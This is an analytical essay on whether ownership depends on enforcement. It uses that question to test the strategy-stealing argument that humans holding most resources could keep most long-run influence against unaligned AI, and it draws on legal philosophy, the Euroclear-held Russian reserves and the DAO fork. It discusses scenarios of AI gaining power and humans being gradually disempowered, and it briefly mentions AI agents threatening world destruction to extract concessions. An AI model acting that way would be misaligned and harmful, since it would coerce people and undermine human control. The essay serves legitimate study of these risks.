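# Property rights as claims that depend on enforcement, and what this means for keeping a share of influence

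## What does the strategy-stealing argument assume about resources?

A property right is a recognised claim to use a thing, exclude others from it or transfer it, with a matching duty on everyone else. Possession is physical control of a thing, whether or not anyone recognises a right to it. A thief possesses a stolen bicycle, but the victim still owns it. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about what ownership amounts to beyond other people's willingness to honour it, backed by courts and police. That question now bears on a debate about whether a group that holds most of the world's resources can expect to keep most of the influence over the distant future.

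In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano argued, with qualifications, that a well-resourced majority can roughly hold its position by copying whatever its rivals do well. Christiano works on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what their makers and users want. One objection to his argument is that money, land and compute (the hardware on which AI systems run) are claims that keep their value only while somebody enforces them. On this view, a group that wants to keep its share must keep its standing with the enforcers, and it may not be possible for anyone to own 99% of that standing.

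### Stealing a strategy

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games like noughts and crosses, in which two players take turns and both see the whole board. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. If the strategy later required the square she had already taken, she would take another one, since an extra mark is never a disadvantage. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

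The proof works only if both players have the same moves with the same results and an extra move never hurts. Chess fails the second condition because in some positions any move hurts the player who has to make it. Go, as now played, fails the first because the second player receives compensation points. Christiano's argument keeps only the idea of symmetry. In his setting, many parties act at once, each ends up with a fraction of the total, and the copying is literal.

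### From 99% of the resources to 99% of the influence

Christiano imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and that unaligned AI, meaning AI systems with goals that their makers and users do not share, controls the other 1%. One might hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources would then go to things that humans like.

A starting lead does not by itself secure a lasting share of influence. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives an example in which someone has $100 and mistakenly hands $50 to a rival firm. The rival triples its money every year, while she only doubles hers. After ten years she has less than 2% of their combined wealth, and her share keeps shrinking towards zero. Long-run shares depend on growth rates, so the majority must be able to grow as fast as the minority.

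The strategy-stealing assumption holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that the humans can decide later what to do with the influence, a condition Christiano includes because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can start making them at once, while the humans copy only the part of its plan that builds up resources and influence.

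The step from equal strategies to proportional results comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her model, each of n players submits an action and receives a share of the total. The shares depend on everyone's actions and on X, a fact about the environment that the players may not know. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1, which is why she calls the game "unit-sum". The game is symmetric if relabelling the players merely relabels the shares, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who act on a joint policy, which may involve chance.

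Her main theorem concerns coalitions that contain at least (k−1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1. Given the other side's policy, such a coalition has a policy of its own that yields at least (k−1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever X turns out to be. The proof is short, and k = 100 gives Christiano's case:

1. Take 100 players, of which the AI controls one and the humans control 99.
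2. The AI chooses its action by some policy, perhaps a randomised one.
3. Each human player independently chooses an action by the same policy.
4. Only their labels now distinguish the hundred players, and in a symmetric game labels make no difference, so every player expects the same share, r.
5. The shares add up to 1, so 100r = 1 and r = 1/100. The AI expects 1% and the humans together expect 99%.

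The humans don't need to know X for this to work, because if the AI's policy suits the environment well, so do the 99 copies. They also don't need to coordinate better than the AI does, since each copy draws its action separately. Taylor stresses this because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a plan that relied on a secret shared among the whole majority would be fragile.

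Taylor agreed with a commenter that her theorem guarantees the majority only a fraction in line with its size. The commenter added that nobody can improve this bound in general, because in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players cannot get more than half of the total. The rounding in the bound matters little for very large coalitions, and one with 98.9% of the players is still guaranteed 89/90 of the shares, or about 98.9%.

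Taylor's theorem protects only the majority, because the majority can copy the minority's strategy. Taylor proves that minorities get no such protection with another game. Each player names a number from 1 to k, and those who named the most popular number split everything equally. A majority coalition picks a number at random and has all its members name it. Outsiders can only guess the number, so together they expect at most 1/k of the total. With k = 1,000, a coalition of 49% of the players expects at most 0.1%. The game is perfectly symmetric, so symmetry alone does not make rewards proportional to holdings on both sides. Humans with 99% have no reason to fear this game as long as they act as one coalition.

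### What the model takes for granted

Taylor's theorem is about numbers of players, so applying it to Christiano's example, which is about amounts of resources, requires treating each percentage point of the world's resources as an interchangeable player. Each of these players must also stay in the same coalition until the shares are distributed. The model has no stage at which a human player's right to take part can be disputed.

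Players in a symmetric game may rob one another, provided that each could have robbed the others in the same way and with the same success. But the rule that assigns payoffs can't depend on who the players are. Suppose a court upheld land titles when humans held them and threw out identical titles held by AIs, or did the opposite. The two sides could then take exactly the same actions and get different results, and step 4 of the proof would fail. Taylor's symmetry condition therefore includes something like an impartial enforcer, or else no enforcer and equal means of self-defence.

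Taylor also points out that copying a strategy requires knowing what it is, and that in the real world the right action depends on the actor's circumstances, such as location. She therefore suggests reading each action as a way of "turning one's context into a resource-gathering strategy", but concedes that it is not obvious how to read another agent's behaviour this way. If an AI mines the hill beneath it, people in the next valley can copy the general method of digging where they are, but they do not get the hill. A party's circumstances also include its legal and political standing, so a firm that copies a rival's bid for a government contract does not gain the rival's contacts in the ministry.

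*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* restates the symmetry argument in terms that make power look much like property. It starts from the premise that humanity now has 100% of "power", defined roughly as flexible influence over the future. Humanity then gives 10% to an AI system by mistake, divides itself into nine parts with 10% each, and has each part copy the AI. The essay compares this to a hedge fund with a million dollars that loses $100,000 to a competitor and splits the rest among nine smaller funds. It gives two ways the approach can fail. The majority may be unable to understand the strategy, for example because a competitor keeps its methods secret. Or it may understand the strategy but be unable to carry it out, just as a human who knows that a Go program searches millions of positions cannot do the same.

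Both of these are failures to copy a strategy rather than failures to keep resources. The essay does describe one way of losing power, which it compares to a saver putting money into a Ponzi scheme and being unable to get it back. In the same analogy, reliable investment funds return the money on request, but the essay does not explain why. Presumably part of the reason is that a fund that refused would be taken to court.

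### Resources and influence

Influence, broadly, is the ability to change what happens, and a party can have it through its own resources or through other people's decisions. The term "flexible resource" is narrower and means something its holder can use for many purposes and can decide later how to use. Money is the standard example. A billionaire and a trusted judge both have influence, but only the billionaire can save hers and leave it to her children.

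Christiano thinks that long-term outcomes depend on which outcomes are achievable and on how much weight different preferences carry. In his view, people alive now can do little to change what is achievable, short of causing extinction, because it depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Their decisions change the timing of space settlement by decades, while the relevant astronomical processes take millions of millennia. So people compete over how much weight their preferences carry. He observes that one of the main ways preferences carry weight today is that the agents who hold them control "resources and other forms of influence".

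He thinks copying works best for acquiring resources. An aligned AI can follow an unaligned AI's money-making strategy exactly, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead", and he thinks the same holds for most other kinds of resource gathering. Money suits the argument because a thousand dollars buys the same goods whatever the holder's aims, and the holder can wait before spending it. But money in a bank is also about as pure an example as there is of a resource that consists of other people's commitments. The balance is a record of what the bank owes, and it is useful to the holder only if the bank pays and the shopkeeper accepts the payment.

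He is more cautious about influence that depends on other people. A strategy of working mainly with those who share one's values can be copied only by people whose values are at least as common, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not the reverse. He also imagines a parliament with obscure rules, in which some manoeuvre gives one set of values an advantage that no rival can copy. He suggests only that strategy stealing may work for whole groups if they keep the option of setting up a different parliament that does not favour particular values, and he calls even this unclear.

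Christiano's remark about markets comes from a discussion of whether institutions might come to pursue their own agendas at the expense of humans. He thinks they are too weak to do so for now. A company of 10,000 people may be much smarter than any individual, but most of its influence goes into wages and dividends for the people allied with it. Bureaucracies can drift away from what any individual wants, but they are poor at defending themselves. The market, if it counts as an organisation at all, is even worse at this, and the humans who benefit from it have to defend it. Christiano finds this weakness mildly reassuring because it makes institutions less of a threat to humans, but it is less reassuring for an owner whose bank account depends on a market that cannot protect itself. The advice to copy the AI and bank the proceeds therefore assumes that enough people, with enough strength,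 will keep protecting the market.

### How firmly Christiano holds the assumption

He admits that he has no clean argument for it and calls it a plausible default, to be tested by looking for ways it fails. He lists eleven. The one he takes most seriously is that humans may not know how to build aligned AI at all, in which case they cannot copy a strategy that begins with building a very smart AI. Another concerns bargaining, where 1% of agents might threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half. A third concerns ordinary human spending. If the AI devotes everything to the long run and humans devote only a tenth, the AI's 1% could grow to about 10% of the influence. He suggests that the majority might recover some of that, for example by taxing savers, but this assumes that the tax authority sides with the majority. None of the eleven headings is specifically about the loss of enforcement,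 though bargaining and the drift of institutions come close.

Christiano concludes that strategy stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation for people to act on while they study the exceptions. Many of the 23 people who answered a poll attached to his post doubted that the approximation is good enough. The probabilities given ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. The respondents were self-selected, so the results describe only a few interested readers.

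In a comment on the post, Wei Dai suggested that Christiano was using "assumption" to recommend a goal, namely working on whatever would make the statement true. Christiano replied that he had meant a premise to adopt for the sake of argument, and agreed that the research goal deserved a better name. Wei Dai also pointed out that people slide from the claim that humans can capture a proportional amount of flexible influence to the stronger claim that things will then turn out well. The objection about property is aimed at the weaker claim, since it concerns whether humans would keep their influence, regardless of how they used it.

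### The objection in five premises

Jan Kulveit has come closest to publishing the opening steps of this objection, although he was criticizing economists, not Christiano. His essay on economic forecasts for a world with artificial general intelligence, *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), complains that most economic models assume well-defined and enforced property rights. He writes that in practice a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a corporation, and that enforcement ultimately depends on the state's monopoly on violence, its capacity to monitor what people do, and its will to act as an independent enforcer. He cites totalitarian, communist, colonial and despotic regimes as evidence that "private property depends on power".

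The full objection goes further than this. The wording and the numbering below are a reconstruction.

1. A holding serves its owner only while other people comply with the owner's claim.
2. Enforcing institutions and shared norms produce that compliance.
3. A lasting share of resources therefore requires those institutions to go on recognising the owner's claim.
4. In the long run, keeping that recognition takes influence over the institutions.
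5. Influence over an institution is not itself a holding that anyone can keep as a share.

If all five are true, a group cannot secure its share of influence over the future just by holding and growing its share of resources.

Premise 1 requires the value of money, land and compute to come mainly from what other people do or refrain from doing, and very little from physical control. The premise's "only" is a strong word, and a farmer with a rifle and a full barn may be a counterexample, since he controls his grain physically. The objection also requires humans' holdings to depend on enforcement more than the AI's do. Suppose humans hold 99 units for each one the AI holds. If enforcement vanished and every holding lost nine tenths of its value, the ratio would still be 99 to 1. If instead the humans' holdings kept a hundredth of their value and the AI's kept all of theirs, the ratio would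 fall to 0.99 to 1, or about even.

Premise 2 depends on the causal claim that people would stop complying if there were no courts, police or disapproval from neighbours. This has to be true of people in general, not just of the few who would steal if they could. The premise is easier to defend the more broadly "norm" is defined. If any stable habit of leaving other people's things alone counts as a norm, the premise is nearly true by definition, but it then gives less support to the later steps, because a habit has no officials to influence.

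Premise 3 follows from the first two premises only if two further assumptions hold. The first is that owners cannot replace the institutions with their own guards, walls or machines. The second is that the institutions can stop recognising one group's claims while still recognising everyone else's. If they could only drop all claims at once, all owners would be allies.

Premise 4 makes the objection a claim about history and politics. It requires that institutions do not protect, over long periods, owners who have no influence over them, whether to secure tax revenue and investment or out of habit. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one way protection might lapse. It argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well because they needed people's work, and that a state living on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to keep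 its citizens represented. It also notes how quickly societies have changed course before, and that "[p]roperty can be seized". Premise 4 conflicts with Guive Assadi's view, in *The case for AI property rights*, that secure property is a focal point, an arrangement people keep to because each expects the others to, and does not depend on the balance of hard power.

Premise 5 depends on defining a share as a fraction of a total that one party can keep, divide or transfer independently of the others. For the premise to hold, influence over a court or a legislature must lack that independence, so that the value of a party's votes, allies or appointments depends on how everyone else aligns. Christiano's parliament with obscure rules is one example, and Taylor's number-naming game is another, since 49% of its players can end up with almost nothing. The objection needs this premise because, if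 everyone could buy influence over enforcers by the unit at the same price, the holders of 99% of the money could buy 99% of that influence, and the copying argument would then apply to influence over enforcers too.

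## Is ownership more than a claim that others honour?

Suppose a woman owns a house that she has mortgaged to a bank and let to a tenant for a year. While the tenant is abroad, a squatter changes the locks and moves in. A neighbour may think the squatter ought to have the house, since he has nowhere else to live and the owner has four other houses. The land registry still names the woman as owner, but for now only the squatter can use the house.

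People use the word "property" for what someone morally ought to have, what the law recognises as theirs, and what they can in fact use and keep others out of. These usually coincide, so people rarely need to say which one they mean. The objection to strategy-stealing is about effective control, the ability to use things and exclude others. A group with a perfect moral and legal case for 99% of the world's resources, but no way to use them, would have little influence to keep. Much of the philosophical literature is about moral entitlement, and many of its disputes don't affect the objection.

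### Ownership as a set of relations between people

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone defined property as one man's "sole and despotic dominion" over external things (quoted in Waldron and Penner 2026, *Notes to Property and Ownership*). Nobody has that kind of dominion over the house. The tenant can keep the owner out until the lease ends, and the bank can sell the house if she stops paying the mortgage.

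The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld offered a more exact way to describe such cases in *Hohfeld on Rights* (1919), an extract from his book on legal concepts. He argued that lawyers use the word "right" for four different things. Each is a relation between two people, with a counterpart on the other person's side.

| What one person has | What it means | What the other person has | Example from the house |
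|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The other person must do something, or refrain from it | Duty | The owner must stay out while the lease runs, and the tenant has a claim that she do so |
| Privilege | The holder has no duty to refrain | No-right | The tenant may sleep there, and the owner has no claim that he stop |
| Power | The holder can change someone's legal position | Liability | After a default, the bank can sell the house and end the owner's title |
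| Immunity | The other person cannot change the holder's legal position | Disability | The squatter cannot transfer the owner's title to anyone |

People ordinarily call all of these "property rights". For Hohfeld, the owner's claim that strangers keep out is equivalent to each stranger's duty to keep out. About a century earlier, Bentham argued in *Principles of the Civil Code* that the law cannot create a right for one person without burdening someone else.

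Hohfeld's shrimp salad example shows how little a privilege is worth by itself. The salad's owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they don't agree not to interfere. He wrongs nobody by eating it, and an owner who holds the dish so tightly that he can't eat doesn't wrong him. Who gets the salad depends on who can keep hold of the dish. A claim would give the owners a duty to let him eat, but a duty doesn't physically restrain anyone. Similarly, the squatter is still in the kitchen even though the owner and the tenant both have claims that he leave.

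An owner holds her claim against everyone, which on Hohfeld's analysis means against each person separately. Sreenivasan (2024) explains in *Rights in Rem and the Multital Ménagerie* that a landowner has as many claims against trespass as there are other people in the world, or in the jurisdiction if the right is a legal one. If she lets two friends in, she gives up her claims against those two and keeps the rest. Every new person automatically comes under the same duty not to trespass. Someone who hopes to hold a share of resources into the distant future therefore relies mostly on people who do not exist yet to honour her claim.

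James Penner, a philosopher of property law, objects that so many separate rights require people to know too much. Sreenivasan accepts the substance of this objection and amends Hohfeld's analysis to avoid it. Newman (2017), in *Hohfeld and the Theory of in Rem Rights*, also thinks that Hohfeld missed how useful it is to distinguish rights in things from rights against particular people. Part of that usefulness is practical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), an advantage of exclusive ownership is that people need to know very little to follow the rule "if it is not yours, keep off". Someone who walks past a parked car needs to know only that it isn't hers, and she will leave it alone whether it belongs to a judge or a cleaner. Everyday compliance may therefore have little to do with the owner's influence, which is a problem for premise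 4 of the objection but not for premise 1.

Hohfeld points out that a stranger has no power to transfer a landowner's title, but a sheriff with a court order to sell her land does. The sheriff may be able to sell only some of her plots. Her claims against trespassers don't prevent the sale, because a sheriff who carries out a valid order breaks no duty. An owner therefore depends on ordinary people to keep the rules and on officials and legislators not to use their powers against her.

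Immunities of this kind do not always pass to a new owner along with the property. Hohfeld cites *Morgan v. Louisiana*, in which the United States Supreme Court held that a railroad company's tax exemption did not pass to the buyer when creditors foreclosed and sold the company's property and franchise.

### Law and convention as the source of property

Thomas Hobbes thought that there was no natural "mine" or "thine". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that property rules come from a sovereign whose commands keep the peace, so that people can safely take on projects they could not protect by their own strength. In Hohfeld's much later vocabulary, people without a sovereign have a privilege to take anything but no claim that anyone else leave it alone.

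A modern owner still relies on the sovereign in this way. The encyclopedia gives the example of Jennifer, who owns a steel factory and wants to close it. Her employees occupy the factory to keep it running. She can call the police to evict them, and she doesn't even have to pay for the eviction herself.

Bentham argued that property depends on law for its existence as well as its protection, writing that "property and law are born and must die together". He defined property as an expectation of benefiting from a thing, and thought that only law could make this expectation strong and lasting. Holding a thing is neither necessary nor sufficient for owning it, since a person may own a piece of cloth on the other side of the world but not the coat he is wearing. Bentham called security "entirely the work of the laws". Without law, a hunter who hides his prey in a cave can expect to keep it only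 until a rival finds it, or until he falls asleep or meets someone stronger.

The slogan is easier to defend than it looks, because Bentham used "law" very broadly. He counts even the slightest agreement between the hunters to respect each other's prey as law. Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the ‘Economics of Property Rights’ Devalues Property and Legal Rights*, reserves "law" for societies with a state, a legislature and organised courts, and treats customary control in stateless societies as possession. The hunters' agreement therefore creates property in Bentham's sense but not in Hodgson's, although their behaviour is the same under either definition. David Hume's view that property conventions can grow out of mutual restraint, without a sovereign, also fits Bentham's definition better than Hodgson's.

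The philosopher John Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), explained how agreement can give a thing a function that its physical features don't give it. He called these status functions and described them by the formula "X counts as Y in context C", as when a piece of paper counts as money in a particular country. In one of his examples, a tribe builds a wall around its territory, which keeps outsiders out because they can't climb it. The wall gradually crumbles into a line of stones. If everyone goes on treating the line as a boundary, it still keeps outsiders out, though anyone could step over it. A title deed works like the line of stones, as does the database row that Kulveit gives as an example of modern ownership. On Searle's account, such a status lasts only as long as enough people accept it. The formula doesn't specify why they accept it. Some people may respect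 a boundary because they fear the police, and others because they have never thought of trespassing.

In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel use the idea that property is conventional to argue against the common view that people own their pre-tax income and that taxation takes part of it. They argue that nobody would have that income without the markets and courts that a government supports through taxes, and that what a person owns is what she is entitled to under the whole legal system, including its tax rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their target is the view that property rights are a moral obstacle to redistribution.

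Their argument is about what a government may do to owners, and is not a prediction of what governments will do. Even if law creates property, property need not be insecure. Bentham thought a legislator's first duty was to maintain the existing distribution, whatever it was. He applied this to America, where the cultivator owned his land, and to Russia, where he was a slave. Few people would now accept that conclusion, but it shows that someone can fully believe that law creates property and still want the law never to disturb it.

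### Rights that people have before there is a state

John Locke held that people can acquire property without any social decision. He argued that God gave the earth to everyone in common, but that each person owns his own labour, and when he mixes it with something from the common stock, that thing becomes his. When Locke introduces this idea, he adds the condition that "enough and as good" be left for others. He thought that if people had waited for everyone's consent, they would have starved despite the plenty around them. In his account, markets develop after the first appropriations, inequality and envy follow, and people set up governments to protect the property they already have.

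Robert Nozick argued that the justice of a holding depends on its history: how someone first acquired it and how it passed from one owner to the next. On this view, a redistributive tax may violate rights that the state did not create. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick accepted that a modern state need not respect holdings that could have had a just origin but in fact did not.

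Locke and Nozick disagree with Bentham about what creates a property right, but they can accept that effective control needs enforcement. Suppose a farmer clears some unowned land and armed neighbours drive her off before the harvest. On Locke's view the field is still hers, but she has lost the harvest. A police force would have secured her harvest without making her right any more valid. Locke's account of government depends on this distinction between having a right and being able to exercise it, because people would have no reason to set up a government to protect their property if the right alone protected it.

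Lockean property rights are also claims against everyone. Sreenivasan uses them as an example of rights that only some people acquire, by working on something, but that place a duty on everybody. So a natural right, like a legal one, matters in practice only if other people keep their duties or someone makes them.

One of the main uses of Locke's theory today is to defend indigenous peoples' claims to land. Locke himself doubted that hunters or nomads owned the land they moved across, but the argument from first possession can support their claims. It implies that a people may still rightfully own land that settlers took generations ago, even though they have had no crops or rent from it since. That would be a clear example of a right without effective control, and for a Lockean it is a reason to demand restitution.

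Immanuel Kant took a position between Locke and Bentham. He agreed with Locke that a person may take possession of a thing without first asking everyone, because it would be an affront to human agency if usable things could never become anyone's. But a farmer who claims a field places a new duty on everybody else, and Kant denied that one person could fully bind others by her own act. Her acquisition is therefore only provisional until people enter a civil constitution that settles who owns what on terms fair to all. Kant also argued, in his *Doctrine of Right*, that nobody has to leave other people's things alone without some assurance that they will do the same for him. Without a court, the farmer loses her harvest on either view, but on Locke's view the lack of a court affects only her chances of getting her neighbours to keep their duty, whereas on Kant's it affects the duty itself.

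### Barzel's economic and legal rights

The economist Yoram Barzel called effective control "economic property rights". In a 1997 passage that Hodgson quotes, he distinguishes these rights, the ability to enjoy a piece of property, from "legal" ones, which the state assigns. He thought that people ultimately want economic rights and that legal rights are mainly a means to them. In 1994 he had defined property as the value a person herself places, in expected terms, on her ability to consume what an asset provides or to exchange it. Foss (2007), in *Barzel on Property Rights*, considers the attention to expectations a useful innovation but finds it confusing to call the valuation, rather than the abilities, a property right.

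An invented example shows how economic and legal rights differ. A thief steals a painting worth $10,000 to its owner, who has a 10% chance of getting it back. Her economic right is now worth about $1,000, although her legal right is unchanged. The thief can sell the painting for only $3,000 and has a 50% chance of being caught before he does. He has no legal right, but his economic right is worth about $1,500, more than the owner's.

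Hodgson thinks this misuses the word "right". In his view, a right requires recognition by a legitimate authority, so the thief has only possession. He cites Daniel Cole and Peter Grossman, who criticised economists' use of the term in *The Meaning of Property Rights* (2002). He finds the same confusion between property and possession in Karl Marx, who wanted to abolish private property, and in Ludwig von Mises, who wanted to defend it. Hodgson complains that a similar definition by the economist Douglas Allen, the ability to exercise a choice freely, would apply to animals and robots. That is a fair criticism of Allen's wording as a definition of property. But its breadth is useful in a dispute about humans and unaligned AI, because there we need to compare what different parties can do with resources, including parties that no court recognises as owners.

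Barzel (2015), in *What are ‘property rights’, and why do they matter?*, replied that he was separating two concepts that other writers confuse, and that he used both to analyse behaviour, not to make moral judgements. He also said that neither kind of right is ever complete. Hodgson's charge also isn't quite right about what Barzel's "economic right" covers, because the term includes whatever a person can get from a thing through other people. A landlord who lives abroad doesn't physically control her flat, but she can collect rent on it and sell it, so she has a large economic right without possession.

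Hodgson's criticism goes beyond vocabulary on two points. He argues that legal title lets owners do things that mere possession does not. A bank will lend against a house because it can identify the owner and has a legal claim to the house if she defaults. The squatter can sleep in the house but can't get a mortgage on it. Hodgson also reports that private firms in China, many of them already profitable, lobbied successfully for constitutional protection in 2004 and a new property law in 2007. They evidently valued legal recognition. Barzel could agree, since he thinks legal rights are a means to economic ones.

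Hodgson also considers why people obey the law. He cites Tom Tyler's survey of several hundred people in Chicago, which found that the chance of punishment had little effect on whether they obeyed the law compared with their sense of obligation. This supports counting shared norms, as well as police, among the things that protect owners. But Tyler questioned people in a city with working courts, so his results cannot show how long the sense of obligation would last without them. Hodgson also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments as evidence that people are disposed to obey authority. Most adults in the experiments gave what they believed were painful or even dangerous electric shocks because a supposed scientist told them to. The same disposition could harm owners, because people who respect property out of deference to officials may help to seize it when the officials change their minds.

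### What premise 1 needs

Under Premise 1, a holding serves its owner only while others comply with her claim. This premise is about effective control, so defending it doesn't require showing that Locke was wrong about where rights come from, or that Murphy and Nagel were right about tax. It also doesn't matter whether a right in a house is millions of separate relations between people or a single relation to a thing, since other people have duties under both views.

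Neither Bentham nor Hodgson establishes the premise, though. If "property" means a claim that the law backs, then property ends by definition when legal enforcement ends, but we can't infer from this how much worse off the owner would be. The farmer with a rifle and a full barn would no longer own his grain in Hodgson's sense, but he would go on eating it. Hohfeld's analysis doesn't settle the matter either. Every claim comes with a duty, but it doesn't follow that a thing is useful only when people keep that duty.

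The premise needs evidence about particular assets, because it depends on how much of an owner's economic right, in Barzel's sense, would disappear if other people stopped honouring her claim. The loss would be small for things that work physically, like Searle's wall, and almost total for things that work only because people recognise them, like his line of stones. The house is a mixture of the two. Without enforcement, the squatter could still sleep in it, but the owner could not collect rent and the bank's mortgage would be worthless.

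## What would money, land and compute be worth to an owner if nobody enforced ownership?

One way to compare assets is by how much of their value a holder would keep if outside enforcement stopped. Without courts, police, or neighbours who shun or punish thieves, she could still rely on her own strength, locks and guards. The retained fraction of a holding is the share of its value that she would still command. It is close to 1 for grain in a well-defended barn and close to 0 for a claim that is useful only if other people honour it.

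Nobody has measured what fraction of an asset's value its owner would keep if nobody enforced ownership, so any numbers for this are illustrations. But for each asset, we can trace who has to act, or hold back, before the owner gets any use from it.

### Money

Suppose a woman with $1,000 in the bank wants to buy a bicycle online. Her bank has to acknowledge that it owes her the money and be able to pay. The operators of the payment system have to pass on her instruction, the seller's bank has to credit the seller, and the seller has to accept the credit as payment. If her bank refuses, she can sue, and a court can force it to pay. Without a court, she has only a record on someone else's computer. The bank might still pay because its other customers would leave if it didn't, but the threat of their leaving is also a form of outside enforcement.

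An owner who holds cash doesn't depend on banks. She can hand over banknotes without anyone's permission, and a thief has to find them first. But banknotes are useful only in trade. Sellers accept them because they expect other people to do the same, and the issuer can withdraw them from circulation. A shopkeeper who refuses her banknotes violates no property right of hers, so part of the value of cash depends on people's willingness to trade rather than on respect for ownership. The two are connected, though, since few people would sell anything if they expected someone to steal the proceeds.

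Gold has no issuer who could cancel it, and an amount small enough to hide easily can be worth a lot. Its owner still has to guard it, and she has to find a buyer because few people have a direct use for it. If she keeps it in a company's vault, she depends on the company to return it, as a bank depositor does.

Even a state with an army and its own courts can lose the use of a deposit. Much of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves are at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks, central banks and other investors and settles their trades. *The Euroclear Saga* (Balliauw, 2026) describes how the war in Ukraine made this obscure company strategically important. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the EU prohibited all transactions related to managing the Russian central bank's reserves and assets. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, calls these assets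 "immobilised" (*Immobilised Russian assets*).

The securities still pay interest and mature. Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 200 Milliarden Euro* (2026) reports that the resulting cash builds up at Euroclear, which invests it and earned €3.6 billion in interest in the first nine months of 2026. A special EU levy takes a large part of the profits. By August 2026 Euroclear had paid about €8 billion to the EU, which uses the money to support Ukraine. The EU has not confiscated the capital.

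EU member states normally have to renew sanctions unanimously every six months, so a single government could have ended the ban on returning Russian central bank assets to Russia. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, a paper for the Swedish research institute SIEPS, describes how the EU avoided this in December 2025 by using a different treaty article, so that states such as Hungary and Slovakia had no veto. The ban is now set out in Council Regulation 2025/2600 of 12 December (Harneys, *EU measures target Russian Central Bank assets*, 2026). According to Fortune (2025), it will last until Russia ends its war and compensates Ukraine for the damage.

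At the end of September 2026, Euroclear Bank held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets, not all of which belonged to Russia's central bank. Earlier in the year, when the total was €193 billion, private Russian investors owned about €13 billion of it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Banker's *Euroclear облекчи правилата за притежателите на замразени руски ценни книжа* (2026).

The central bank has gone to court in Luxembourg and Moscow. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay it about €200.1 billion in damages, and on 22 October a higher court rejected Euroclear's last appeal. The central bank still cannot use the money. After the May ruling, Euroclear said that the assets remained frozen and that it did not recognise the court's jurisdiction, according to Gazeta.Ru's *В Euroclear высказались о судьбе замороженных активов России* (2026).

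In Barzel's terms, the central bank has kept its legal right to the money but lost most of its economic right. The EU might still release the money one day, but the Moscow judgment does little to make that more likely because the accounts are in Belgium. Euroclear does expect to lose cases in Russia, and in the first nine months of 2026 it set aside €162 million for claims there, less than a thousandth of what the court awarded.

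The reserves are also evidence about premise 3 of the objection, that institutions can drop one party's claims while honouring everyone else's. Euroclear has kept the Russian reserves blocked for more than four years while continuing to serve its other clients, and Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) quotes its claim to "record business income". The EU has been much more cautious about taking the capital than about blocking it. Senior officials told the Kyiv Independent that using the assets would be at the bottom of the Commission's list of ways to fund Ukraine. An ordinary depositor can't infer much about her own risk from the treatment of a state at war, but her deposit is the same kind of promise as the reserves.

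### A ledger without a bank

Cryptocurrency is meant to work without a bank. Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, exists as entries in a shared ledger, or blockchain, and many computers each keep a copy. A holder spends ether by signing a transaction with a secret key. In 2016, computers called miners competed to add batches of transactions, known as blocks, to the ledger, and no bank clerk could refuse a valid payment. A theft that year showed that holders still needed enough other people to run the same ledger.

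The DAO was an investment fund that ran as code on Ethereum and let its investors vote on which projects to finance. They put in almost 12 million ether, about 14% of the total supply, according to DuPont (2017). In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the code to drain ether worth between $50 million and $60 million. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares the flaw to a cash machine that lets a customer make several withdrawals before it updates her balance. Because the flaw was in the fund's code and not in Ethereum's, the withdrawals were valid under the network's rules, as Kiffer, Levin and Mislove point out in *Stick a fork in it*.

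Some users argued that the withdrawals should stand because on Ethereum "code is law". Others thought that accepting them would destroy confidence in the network. Many Ethereum developers had their own money in the fund. Ether exchanges blocked the attacker from cashing out, and technical leaders launched counter-attacks to get the money back. DuPont describes this as people returning to the older social ties they had hoped code would replace.

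The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, left the decision to the users. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), a post on the foundation's blog, said that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make it. At block number 1,920,000, new software would move all the ether in a list of the fund's accounts to a recovery contract, from which investors could withdraw one ether for every 100 of their DAO tokens. A vote would determine whether Geth, one of the programs people used to run Ethereum, made this change by default. According to Wikipedia's article *Ethereum Classic*, holders of 5.5% of all ether voted, with 87% of that ether in favour.

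On 20 July the change moved about 12 million ether without using the attacker's key. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that roughly 85% of miners had accepted it.

A minority kept the old ledger, in which the attacker's withdrawals still stood. Their network is now called Ethereum Classic. Its website calls the vote "highly questionable" and argues that the money could have been recovered without rewriting the ledger. Kiffer and colleagues found that the network lost about 90% of its computers at once and produced almost no blocks for most of a day. The average gap between blocks rose to more than 1,200 seconds, compared with a target of 14. After two days the network had adjusted to its smaller size, and over the next two weeks some miners seem to have come back. Kiffer and colleagues could not identify the miners, so they inferred this return from changes in mining difficulty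 on each side.

Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, told users that everyone who had held ether before Ethereum split into two ledgers now had both currencies. A person who had ten ether before the split therefore had ten units on each ledger. Her key gave her the same control over both balances, but their prices could differ widely because each balance was useful only for dealing with people who recognised its ledger.

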